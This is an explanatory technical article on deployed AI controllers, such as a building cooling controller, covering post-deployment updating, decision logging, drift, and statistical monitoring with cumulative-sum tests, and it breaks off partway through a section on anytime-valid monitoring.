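# Monitoring deployed AI controllers, learning from their past decisions, and the risks of updating them in service

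## What an AI controller is and how it can change after deployment

An AI controller is a learned program that repeatedly reads the state of a physical or digital process and chooses actions that change it. Such programs can run cooling systems, steer vehicles, set the dose of an insulin pump or regulate an industrial process. Engineers call the process under control the plant, even when it is a car or a patient's blood glucose, and the rule that turns observations into actions the policy. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the policy. For example, a thermostat switches the cooling on above one temperature and off below another. In an AI controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. One common procedure is reinforcement learning. The program tries actions,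 often in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the score.

The operator of such a controller soon has a long record of its decisions and has to judge how useful that record is. This depends largely on whether the controller still uses the same policy as when it made those decisions, and whether the plant still behaves as it did then.

### The control loop

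A controller works in a loop. It reads the sensors and computes an action, the equipment carries out the action, and the plant responds. The next reading shows the result mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

One example is an AI controller that runs the cooling in an office building (all figures for this building are illustrative). Every five minutes, the controller reads the outdoor temperature and humidity, the temperature of each zone, the electrical load and the temperature of the chilled water. It then sets how cold the chillers should make the water and how fast the fans should run until the next reading. That comes to 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. The controller's designers trained it to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the rooms between 21 and 25 °C.

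Let xₜ be the true state of the building at step t, oₜ the sensor readings, aₜ the action and θ the parameters. The policy is a function π that gives the action, aₜ = π(oₜ; θ). The building's state then changes according to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, wₜ), where wₜ stands for whatever the controller cannot set, such as the weather and the number of people in the rooms. The next readings, oₜ₊₁, depend on xₜ₊₁ and therefore on aₜ.

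A large record can contain relatively few decisions from the times when the plant is under most strain. Decisions made at three in the morning in April are of little use for judging how the controller handles hot afternoons in July. It therefore helps to group decisions by situation, meaning a defined combination of circumstances such as high load with hot weather. If the building has 20 hot days a year with four hours of high load on each, that situation accounts for 960 decisions, less than 1 percent of the year's total.

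### Why acting differs from predicting

A system that only predicts has no such loop. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes an example in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), its account of trial discussions with nuclear companies about possible uses of AI. The model sorts radiographs of welds into those that pass and those that show an unacceptable defect. Its classification of one weld does not affect what the next radiograph shows. Engineers can therefore test it on stored images and expect similar results on later images of the same kind.

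*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, builds its account around the fact that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for its next decision. The same is true of a controller that cools an office building. Suppose it lets the rooms get too warm at noon. Walls and furniture store the heat, so at five past twelve the controller faces a harder problem than it would have after a good decision, and possibly one that was rare in its training. In this way, one error can lead to others. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, includes a warning that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complicated systems, but that relying on them may produce unstable behaviour that ends in crashes.

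The loop also limits what the logs contain. If the policy never chooses very cold water on humid days, a year of logs can't show how the building responds to that choice. The logs are an imperfect test of a replacement policy, because they record the building's state under the old policy, and the new one would have led to a different state by the second or third decision.

### Locked controllers, batch updates and live learning

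After installation an operator can leave the parameters alone, replace them from time to time, or let them change continuously.

A locked controller keeps the parameters it had when it was installed. The office controller installed in March still makes decisions with the same θ the following March. ONR's weld-inspection model is a real design of this type, though it isn't a controller. ONR calls it static because it stops learning once training ends.

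With a batch update, engineers train a new version separately from the live system, test it and then install it. For the office building, they might do this once a month, using the latest records. The National Academies give the example of an automated vehicle that meets a kind of vehicle absent from its training. Its developers have to collect training and verification data on the new kind, retrain the perception system to recognise it, and modify the control system to behave properly around it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same process for language models. A company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and releases it, and conversations with users don't change the parameters between releases. Gao and colleagues note that new parameters for robots need validation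 before release, and that releasing them does not by itself put them in control of any particular robot, so the operator has two chances to stop a bad version.

Live learning uses operational data to change the parameters while the controller is in control. After each five-minute step, the office controller would compare the temperatures it got with those it aimed for and adjust its parameters slightly, so that θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ and on what has just happened. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, acknowledges that continuous learning helps a system adapt to new surroundings and respond to operators' feedback, particularly where the inputs shift slowly over time.

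These arrangements differ in how many decisions each version of the controller makes. The locked office controller makes 105,120 decisions a year with one policy. With monthly batch updates, each version makes about 8,760. If live learning adjusts the parameters after every step, each version makes only one. The live-learning log is as long as the others, but anyone using it as evidence about the present controller has to argue that thousands of slightly different policies behave alike.

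### Parameters, memory and settings

A controller's behaviour can change even when its parameters are locked. It may also draw on stored memory, such as last week's loads or an estimate of how far a sensor reads too high, and on settings that staff enter, such as the permitted temperature range. If mₜ stands for the memory and settings at time t, the policy is aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ). If the building manager raises the upper limit from 25 to 26 °C, the actions change at once while θ stays the same. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that new observations can alter a robot's next action, and memory can keep records or skills for later use, without any update to the parameters.

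Undoing the two sorts of change takes different work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writing about language models, points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its parameters. The problem is slightly less severe for a controller, because an operator who has kept earlier versions can restore one, though the controller then loses anything useful it learned afterwards. A change of settings can also take a locked controller outside the range its testers covered, so "we have not retrained it" is a weak assurance unless the operator controls changes to memory and settings in the same way as changes to parameters.

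### Stale controllers and outdated tests

Leaving a controller locked has a drawback, because the plant and its surroundings keep changing. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the plant or the controller's behaviour that makes earlier evidence less relevant. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) discusses two forms of drift. It is a joint paper of principles by ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who expressly state that it is neither requirements nor guidance. In data drift, the original data no longer represent the data met in operation. For example, a tenant fills one floor of the office building with computers, and the heat loads move outside their old range. In model drift, the model no longer matches what it describes. For example, a chiller wears, and the same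 water setting now removes less heat.

Feedback corrects for some of this. If dirt on a cooling coil means that a fan speed that used to remove 100 kilowatts of heat now removes 80, the rooms warm a little, the next readings show it, and the same policy with the same parameters runs the fans faster. This correction fails when the fans are already at full speed, so a locked controller can appear to work well for months and then fall short on the first very hot afternoon. It also fails when the policy has to act ahead of the readings, for instance by cooling the building at noon for a peak at three, because the amount of early cooling it learned is now too small.

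Some of the mismatch between training data and operational data may exist from the first day of deployment. The National Academies list three causes: the training data may cover part of the operating range poorly, they may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common. Only the last is a change in the world after training. Retraining on operational records can help with all three, and the National Academies consider a continuing loop of data collection and retraining a requirement for systems in open environments, where new situations keep arising.

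Each retraining, however, weakens the evidence gathered for the previous version. According to Adelard, changing a neural network to correct one fault affects its behaviour on every input, including those it handled well, and nobody can yet predict the effect for all but the simplest models. Engineers who retrain the office controller to fix its slow start on Monday mornings may alter what it does on hot afternoons. They also cannot test a few afternoons and assume that the controller will work well in conditions between those tested, because its output can jump between similar inputs. Adelard concludes that developers must repeat all the testing after such a change.

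A controller that learns in service is even harder to show to be safe. Adelard, a consultancy, says the operator would have to show that every change the system could make to itself is safe. It thinks this is "likely to be infeasible in most cases", and most of its analysis assumes a system that does not learn in service. Its conclusion is persuasive for a controller that can change all its parameters, but less so for one that can adjust only two or three numbers within fixed limits, because the set of possible changes is then small enough to examine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes similar remedies, including a limit on how far a system may move from its tested state before someone must evaluate it again, and a separation between stable parts and parts that learn. It says none of them is fully developed.

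The same post explains that if testers examine a model M and M is frozen, people use the model that was tested. If M learns in service, people use M′, then M″, and the test report describes a model that no longer exists. The post's example is a hypothetical coding assistant, but the reasoning also applies to controllers whose parameters change in service. Continuous testing doesn't easily solve the problem, because the system may also learn from the tests. The evaluation of a frozen controller can also become outdated before the next update, although the post treats it as valid until then. The worn chiller, for example, makes last year's test results out of date even though nobody has changed the controller. According to ONR, both planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can invalidate earlier claims about a system's safety.

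### What the nuclear regulators have concluded

The joint paper by three nuclear regulators, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, is relevant here because their industry is used to quantifying failure. The regulators list AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as a possible use in their most demanding category, where a failure could significantly affect safety and staff may have no time to check an output before the equipment acts on it. They say that many AI systems change their behaviour in response to feedback, so earlier confirmation of performance "can quickly become obsolete". They add that retraining may be necessary when conditions change, but it can introduce new biases or overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on other data.

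The regulators also report that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Read literally, this claim is very broad, since any operator can count failures in a log. But it is hard to use that count to predict failures in circumstances the log barely covers, or in a version of the controller that did not produce the log. They therefore look for safety in the surrounding design, for example in conventional components that limit what the AI can make the equipment do.

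Later publications have added detail but have not supplied the missing method for measuring failure. An NRC review of October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026), also written for ONR, leaves the frequency of failures out of its risk table because it may be so hard to determine. Adelard notes that the likelihood of failure on unfamiliar inputs may change, perhaps for the better, when developers retrain a model on operational data. It lists the risk from AI systems that change over time as a subject that still needs research.

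In an April 2026 report that it says is not a formal regulatory position, ONR wrote that research had so far found no suitable way to assure safety and security where failure would have significant consequences. It saw signs, however, that the right architecture might support an adequate case in some applications. All three regulators also support the RegLab project of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported the release of the project's first findings that same month. The findings concern AI that monitors plant data for anomalies, which is a predictor rather than a controller. Even for this use, the participants called for work on standards for verification and validation, according to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

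ONR is less strict than its consultant, Adelard, about retesting. Adelard would repeat all the tests after a change to the model, while ONR holds that not every change requires complete revalidation and asks operators to define in advance how they will assess a change's impact. The two positions differ less than this suggests, because ONR is considering changes of every kind, including maintenance. Replacing a temperature sensor with one of the same type need not require complete revalidation of the office controller, but new parameters might. ONR also suggests that operators begin with strict controls and relax some of them as they gain experience, which assumes that the experience comes from a controller and a plant much like the present ones.

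## Recording each decision with its circumstances

Before relaxing any controls based on past experience, an operator has to know which version of the controller produced that experience, in what conditions and with what results. This evidence comes from decision records, each of which stores the circumstances of one decision, the action taken, the software versions, any intervention and the outcome.

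Ordinary logs tend to scatter this information. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the model's output, the rules applied to it, the other systems involved and the human oversight together. One format already in large-scale use has no field for a person overriding a decision. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes a planned international standard with an information model for logged events. According to VDE, a German technical association, the related European draft separates changes inside an AI system, such as sensor values, from changes in its users or surroundings. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither standard was final.

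### One record, field by field

The table shows a full record, with invented values, of one decision the office cooling controller made on a hot afternoon. The shield is a separate component that replaces any proposed action that would break a safety limit, and the monitor is software that checks for abnormal readings or behaviour.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
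| Time | 14 July 2026, 14:05, decision 170 of 288 that day | Is any decision missing? |
| Sensor readings | Outdoors 33 °C and 62% humidity; warmest zone 24.6 °C; electrical load 410 kW; chilled water 7.1 °C | What information did the controller have? |
| Reading quality | Humidity missing, value carried forward from 13:55; others current | Did a faulty sensor contribute? |
| Settings and memory | Permitted range 21–25 °C; copy of stored memory at 14:05 | Would the same readings give the same action today? |
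| Plant condition | Chiller 1 cleaned 2 July; water sensor calibrated 9 May | Is the plant still comparable? |
| Situation | Hot, high load, weekday afternoon, all chillers available; humid (0.8) or dry (0.2) | Which other decisions belong with this one? |
| Action proposed | Water at 6.0 °C, fans at 85% | What did the policy choose? |
| Best alternative | Water at 6.5 °C, fans at 95%; higher predicted power use | What did the policy reject, and why? |
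| Probability of the action | 0.95 | How might a different policy have done? |
| Action carried out | Water at 6.0 °C, fans at 80%, confirmed by the equipment | What did the plant respond to? |
| Versions | Policy 2026-07, monitor 3.1, shield 2.4 | Does this evidence apply to the present software? |
| Interventions | Shield limited the fans to 80%; operator started a second chiller at 14:12 | Who or what deserves credit for the result? |
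| Outcome and delay | 14:05 to 14:20: warmest zone peaked at 24.8 °C, average cooling power 182 kW | Did the decision work? |

When the controller makes a decision, it should save the readings themselves rather than a pointer to them. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes some systems for choosing a website's news stories that saved only a pointer to a database entry. Another process later changed the entry, so the engineers trained the next policy on information that the earlier policy never had.

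Each record needs a separate field for reading quality because a value filled in for a missing reading looks just like a fresh measurement. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran on the cooling plants of a university and a large mixed-use building. Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. When a reading was briefly missing, the software reused a recent one. This study is the closest real counterpart to the office example, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it involved two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

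The action a controller proposes can differ from the one carried out. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. A log with only the final action mixes the policy's choices with the building system's corrections. To measure the effect of such overrides, Agarwal and colleagues changed 10 percent of the chosen actions in one day of data from the MSN homepage and left the recorded probabilities unchanged. The performance estimated in training then differed from the performance in testing by a factor of 3.0. With correct data, the two agreed to within 5 percent.

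The probability matters if the policy sometimes picks an action at random in order to learn. Suppose the office controller takes its preferred setting 95 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of ten alternatives with equal chance. The recorded probability is 0.95 for the preferred setting and 0.005 for each alternative. Engineers need these numbers to estimate from the log how another policy would have performed. They may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards. The controller in the two cooling trials explored 5 percent of the time, choosing action i with probability

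P(aᵢ) = exp(β · scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · scoreⱼ),

where the scores came from a model that the team retrained every day.

Engineers most easily leave out the alternatives that a controller rejected. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a control system for AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. The system's full records contained the answers to all six, while a plain log of one proposal and one verdict contained the answers to two. The designers chose the questions, which favours their system, but a log without alternatives can't show whether a better action was available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises developers of AI agents to log rejected plans. The cooling controller in the trials scored up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes, so a sensible record would keep only the best few alternatives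 and the reasons for rejecting them.

The outcome of a decision is known only later, and the operator should fix in advance how long to wait for it. Luo and colleagues looked 15 minutes ahead, taking the average power and the highest or lowest value of each quantity that had a limit. If some outcomes are recorded sooner than others, the early ones can bias what engineers learn from the record. A fixed wait also has a drawback in a control loop, because later decisions can fall within the same window. The outcome recorded for the 14:05 decision, for example, is partly the result of the decisions at 14:10 and 14:15.

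### Lost records and actions that never happened

Even a log protected against tampering can be incomplete. In a common design, each entry carries a number computed from its own contents and the entry before it, so a check can detect changes to old entries. But if a crash destroys the newest entries, the remaining entries still pass the check.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested how often announced decisions are missing from the log of a service that decides whether AI agents may carry out particular actions. The service saved each decision before announcing it. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every announced decision was in the log. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before they had reached the disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received,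 with at least one lost in each of five runs. The checks on the chains of log entries detected none of these losses.

In the tests, the log also held 287 decisions whose requests got no answer and 4,548 that reached the client after its two-second deadline. A log entry therefore did not prove that anyone had acted on the decision, so the record of the action carried out should come from the equipment.

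An office controller makes exactly 288 decisions a day, one every 300 seconds, so counting the records reveals a gap. That pace is also slow enough for recording to keep up, since Shaw's service managed a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer on a laptop. The service gives no answer when it can't save a record, but an office controller can't follow that rule because the rooms still need cooling. The operator could instead hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller, or let the AI controller continue and mark the gap.

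Faster controllers may produce more data than the operator can keep. Solozobov suggests brief entries for every event, more detail for a sample of events that cross a threshold, and full records for high-stakes decisions. Detailed records could then accumulate mainly for troubled decisions, and the operator couldn't tell how often decisions in the same circumstances went well. Every entry should therefore include at least the situation and the outcome.

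### Dividing circumstances into situations

A situation should group decisions that pose a similar problem for the controller. For the office building, an engineer might choose five factors: outdoor temperature, humidity, cooling load, time of day and available equipment. If each factor has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 situations. The year's 105,120 decisions then average about 103 per situation, and a sixth factor with four values would reduce that to about 26.

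That average is too generous for hot afternoons under high load. Their 960 decisions a year fix two of the five factors, and the other three still divide them into 64 situations with 15 decisions each on average. Some of the 15 may come from the same afternoon, which makes them weaker evidence than 15 separate days. (How much confidence such small groups justify is a statistical question for a later section.)

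Too few groups, on the other hand, can hide the conditions in which the controller fails. Suppose the controller made 48 of the 960 hot-afternoon decisions while one chiller was out of service. Suppose also that 12 of these let a room get too warm and the other 948 decisions all went well. The failure rate is 1.25 percent for all hot-afternoon decisions but 25 percent for those made with a chiller out of service.

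Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found this kind of weak spot in real data from a program that detects people in road images. The program found 65 percent of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimated the rate for those foggy conditions at 25 percent, using a standard correction for small samples that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The 22 cases barely affected the overall figure, which was based on 24,650 cases.

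There is no correct number of situations, but engineers can start with the factors that change how the plant behaves or how close it runs to its limits. Luo and colleagues used only outdoor temperature and building load when they compared the AI controller with the conventional one. Overall savings were 9 and 13 percent at the two sites, and these two factors were enough to show that savings were larger in cool weather with light loads than in hot weather with heavy loads. They suggest that the AI controller has few options when equipment is near full capacity.

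Keeping the raw readings lets engineers regroup the decisions later, but they should treat new groups as provisional, because drawing a boundary around the known failures can make everything outside it look faultless. Any grouping will also miss some differences. Herd and colleagues give the example of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and they warn that their overall estimate doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to define.

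### Uncertain labels

Sometimes the operator doesn't know which situation applied. In the record above, the humidity reading was ten minutes old, so the label is 0.8 humid and 0.2 dry. Herd and colleagues divide the evidence in the same proportions. If the decision failed, they would count 0.8 of a failure for the humid situation and 0.2 for the dry one.

This is better than forcing a choice, but it blurs the groups. Confidently wrong labels are worse, especially when they move cases from a common situation into a rare one. Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled clear-day cases as foggy, and even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their counts, one percent of the clear-day cases is 42, of which the program found about 27. Adding all 42 to the fog group would raise its estimate from 25 to 50 percent.

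### Looking up similar past decisions

Situations are useful for regular reports, but an operator facing a decision now may want to see the most similar past cases. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says that data centre operators have become more aware of AI's limitations, including its opaque decisions. Looking up similar cases doesn't explain why a neural network chose an action, but it can show what happened when the controller did something similar.

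The software needs a measure of distance. A simple one compares the present readings x with past readings x′:

d(x, x′) = √ Σᵢ wᵢ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / sᵢ)².

Here sᵢ is the normal spread of reading i, which makes degrees and kilowatts comparable, and wᵢ is the weight given to that reading. The software finds the decisions with the smallest distances and keeps those with a similar action. At 14:05 the operator's screen might show 40 such cases, including 34 in which the rooms stayed within limits. It should also show how far away the cases are and which policy versions made the decisions. If the nearest case is from a much cooler day, showing "no comparable cases" is more useful than listing 40.

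Past cases with similar readings can still mislead if the plant has changed since. In the cooling trials, a chiller's own sensor at times read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get 45 °F water. After someone recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the old records would still show 47 °F as safe, although that setting would now exceed the limit by 2 °F. Cleaning a heat exchanger can also make old records misleading, because it immediately raises the chiller's efficiency. The plant-condition field lets the software exclude or flag cases from before such work.

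The readings may also omit relevant circumstances. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) includes an invented log of a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In two successive entries, the monitor intervenes at nearly the same vehicle speed and at similar distances from another object, 23.1 and 22.4 metres. The first intervention is necessary and the second is a false alarm. An operator who saw only speed and distance would treat the two cases as equivalent.

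Past interventions also distort the list. If operators usually overrode the controller's worst proposals, the actions that went ahead were the ones that looked safe to a person. A success rate of 34 in 40 then measures how the controller performed under supervision, and is a weaker guide to whether the proposal on the screen would succeed.

If the controller itself uses the retrieved cases, each new record can change its behaviour, even if the controller is locked. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a robot's store of experience from the memory it distils from that store for use in later tasks. Once the policy uses the records, they count as memory.

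### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some decisions have no recorded outcome. Although a news website can reasonably treat the absence of a click as a zero, a cooling operator can't treat the absence of a temperature alarm as a success, because the sensor may have failed. The operator should keep missing outcomes marked as unknown and check whether they cluster in hard conditions. Luo and colleagues discovered some sensor problems only after the building system had taken over from their controller, when a poorly designed log might have stopped recording.

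A record that only allows success or failure hides near misses. If the limit is 25 °C, a zone that peaks at 24.9 °C and one that peaks at 23 °C both count as successes. Recording how close each zone came to the limit preserves the difference. An operator who notices a problem and turns up a fan by hand also has to record it, or anyone reading the log will think the controller fixed the problem.

Even a record of an intervention doesn't show what would have happened without it. In the example record, the warmest zone peaked at 24.8 °C after the operator started a second chiller. Without the second chiller, the controller's action might have been enough, or the zone might have reached 26 °C. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about vehicles: a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened from data saved before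 the intervention, often by simulation, in which case the answer depends on the simulator. The record should therefore show whether each verdict is based on observation or reconstruction.

A complete log can also include data that don't represent normal operation. The cooling trials alternated daily between the learned and the conventional controller, and the team discarded the first two hours after each change because the previous controller's effects persisted. Without a record of the changes, the team would have attributed those effects to the wrong controller.

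### What a missing failure type can cost

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much it can matter if the type of each failure isn't recorded. Their mathematical analysis considers a vehicle's safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and compares an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only the total. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the evidence and a few stated prior beliefs. Both assessors start out 90 percent confident that the monitor fails no more than about 1.1 times in ten billion decisions, and want to be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below a chosen bound.

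Until the monitor fails, leaving out the type of failure makes no difference. If it fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who ignores failure types needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who accounts for the two types, and believes that neither is rarer than one in 10¹⁵, needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many. If this assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in one of the two ways, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

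The reason is how each assessor calculates the probability of the evidence. Let p be the probability of a false alarm, q the probability of a missed danger and n the number of decisions. With one failure of unknown type, the probability of the evidence is proportional to (p + q)(1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻¹. If the failure is known to be a false alarm, it is proportional to p(1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻¹. A good monitor might fail rarely, and almost always by missing a danger, so its p would be tiny. A single false alarm would then be strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. The first formula can't reflect this because it depends only on the sum p + q.

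At 105,120 decisions a year, an office building's controller would take more than eight million years to reach the first failure in this example. The calculation treats decisions as independent, although successive decisions in a control loop are not, and the results depend heavily on the prior beliefs. The example is still relevant to smaller systems because it shows that an assessor can use a deliberately cautious method and get an overconfident answer because the log omitted a detail.

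When the types of past failures are no longer known, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The office operator can avoid this calculation by recording, for each failure, whether the room became too warm or too cold.

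## Monitoring the live controller and limiting its actions

Many fields in a decision record can also serve as warning signs while the controller is running, if software checks them early enough for a person or another program to act.

### Signals and how early they warn

Gao and colleagues define lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before measuring a monitor's lead time. In the table, the failure is a room in the office building getting warmer than 25 °C, and the warning times are rough estimates for that building.

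| Signal | Likely warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift: weather, loads or occupancy outside their usual range | Days or weeks | A worn chiller when the inputs look normal |
| Prediction error: the gap between the expected and measured response | Hours or days | Bad choices based on good predictions |
| Distance from the limit | Minutes | A sudden breakdown or a faulty temperature sensor |
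| Shield interventions | One decision step | Dangers missing from the shield's model |
| Operator overrides | Depends on who is watching | Anything the staff fail to notice |
| Outcomes | None | Near misses, if the log holds only success or failure |

Input drift can give the earliest warning, but it is weak evidence of danger. A tenant's new computers would trigger an alarm the same day, yet the controller might handle them well.

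Prediction error gives more information about the plant. If a simple model predicts how much heat the chiller removes at each setting, the measured cooling from a worn chiller drops below the prediction even while feedback keeps the rooms comfortable. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. It gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. A delay in carrying out the next action then leaves the robot too little time to stop.

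Distance from the limit is the measure closest to what the operator cares about. A room at 24.4 °C that warms by 0.04 °C a minute will reach 25 °C in 15 minutes. Other plants allow far less time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a monitor meant to warn a quarter of a second before an aircraft fails. It forecasts the aircraft's state that far ahead and compares the forecast with earlier data. The researchers also tested plain distance from the safety limit, which is possible only when engineers can state the limit as a simple formula.

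Counts of operator overrides are hard to interpret. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every deactivation of autonomous mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state's motor vehicle department dropped these counts because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The counts mixed precautionary and routine interventions with responses to real faults. Since 28 April 2026, reports have instead covered braking events, miles driven, immobilised vehicles and system failures relevant to driving, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). An office operator can make overrides more informative by recording the reason for each one.

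A monitor can also detect failures reliably but too late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares two failure detectors for robots. In three of four settings, the older detector's alarms came, on average, after the failure had begun, and in one of those the lag was 27 percent of the run's length. The new detector's alarms came slightly before the failure began. A language model had labelled when each failure began, so these times are approximate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends setting alarm thresholds on separate data, then measuring false alarms, misses and usable lead time before relying on a monitor.

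### The cumulative-sum test

An alarm that checks each prediction error separately will either miss small lasting changes or go off too often. The cumulative-sum test, which dates from the 1950s, adds up small deviations until together they are convincing evidence of a change.

Let xₜ be the reading at time t, and let μ and σ be its mean and standard deviation in normal operation. The software computes yₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ and updates a running sum:

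Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k), with C₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, measured in standard deviations, is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. In normal operation, k pulls the sum back towards zero. The maximum stops the sum from falling below zero during a long good period, which would delay a later alarm. A second, mirror-image sum detects falls.

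The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with μ = 50, σ = 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The readings could be the daily average power, in kilowatts, that a chiller needs for a standard load. The first seven readings come from normal operation, and from the eighth onward the true mean is about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | yₜ | Cₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
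| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm goes off at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. No single reading in the run is more than three standard deviations from 50, so a conventional alarm with that threshold would not have gone off.

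With these settings and a sum in each direction, the test gives a false alarm once every 465 readings on average and takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The conventional alarm gives a false alarm once every 370 readings on average and takes an average of 43.9 to detect the same shift. It detects a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster than the test does, in an average of 2.0 readings rather than 2.6, so operators often run both.

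A rate of one false alarm in 465 readings is fine for daily averages. With a reading every five minutes, the same rate produces a false alarm every 1.6 days, and staff would soon ignore them. Raising h makes false alarms rarer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to language models, restates the classical result that if the sum adds up logarithms of likelihood ratios, setting h = ln γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ readings. For normally distributed readings and a shift of one standard deviation, the recursion above with k = 0.5 is exactly such a sum. To average no more than one false alarm a year in one direction, the office operator would set h = ln 105,120 ≈ 11.6. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading, so detection takes about 23 readings, or just under two hours. The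 delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially, so for slow faults a higher threshold is worth the extra delay.

These figures assume that readings are independent, but successive five-minute readings are not, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. The operator can test the threshold on past data from normal operation, or use hourly or daily averages.

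The test also needs a higher starting point after a repair, because the same fault may still be present. Starting the sum at h/2 rather than zero cuts the average detection time in the textbook example from 10.4 to 6.35 readings, while shortening the average time to a false alarm only from 465 to 430 readings.

A monitor can detect only the kind of change its statistic measures. In *Trivium* (2026), researchers made a program's prediction errors more variable without changing their mean. A cumulative-sum test on the squared errors detected the change in all 20 runs, with a median delay of six episodes, but raised false alarms before the change in three of them. A test on the mean error did no better than chance. A temperature sensor whose readings start to fluctuate around the true temperature would change the errors in the same way.

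### Monitoring that allows constant checking

A cumulative-sum monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test has a similar problem if the operator repeats it after every reading, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. Anytime-valid monitoring instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the results.

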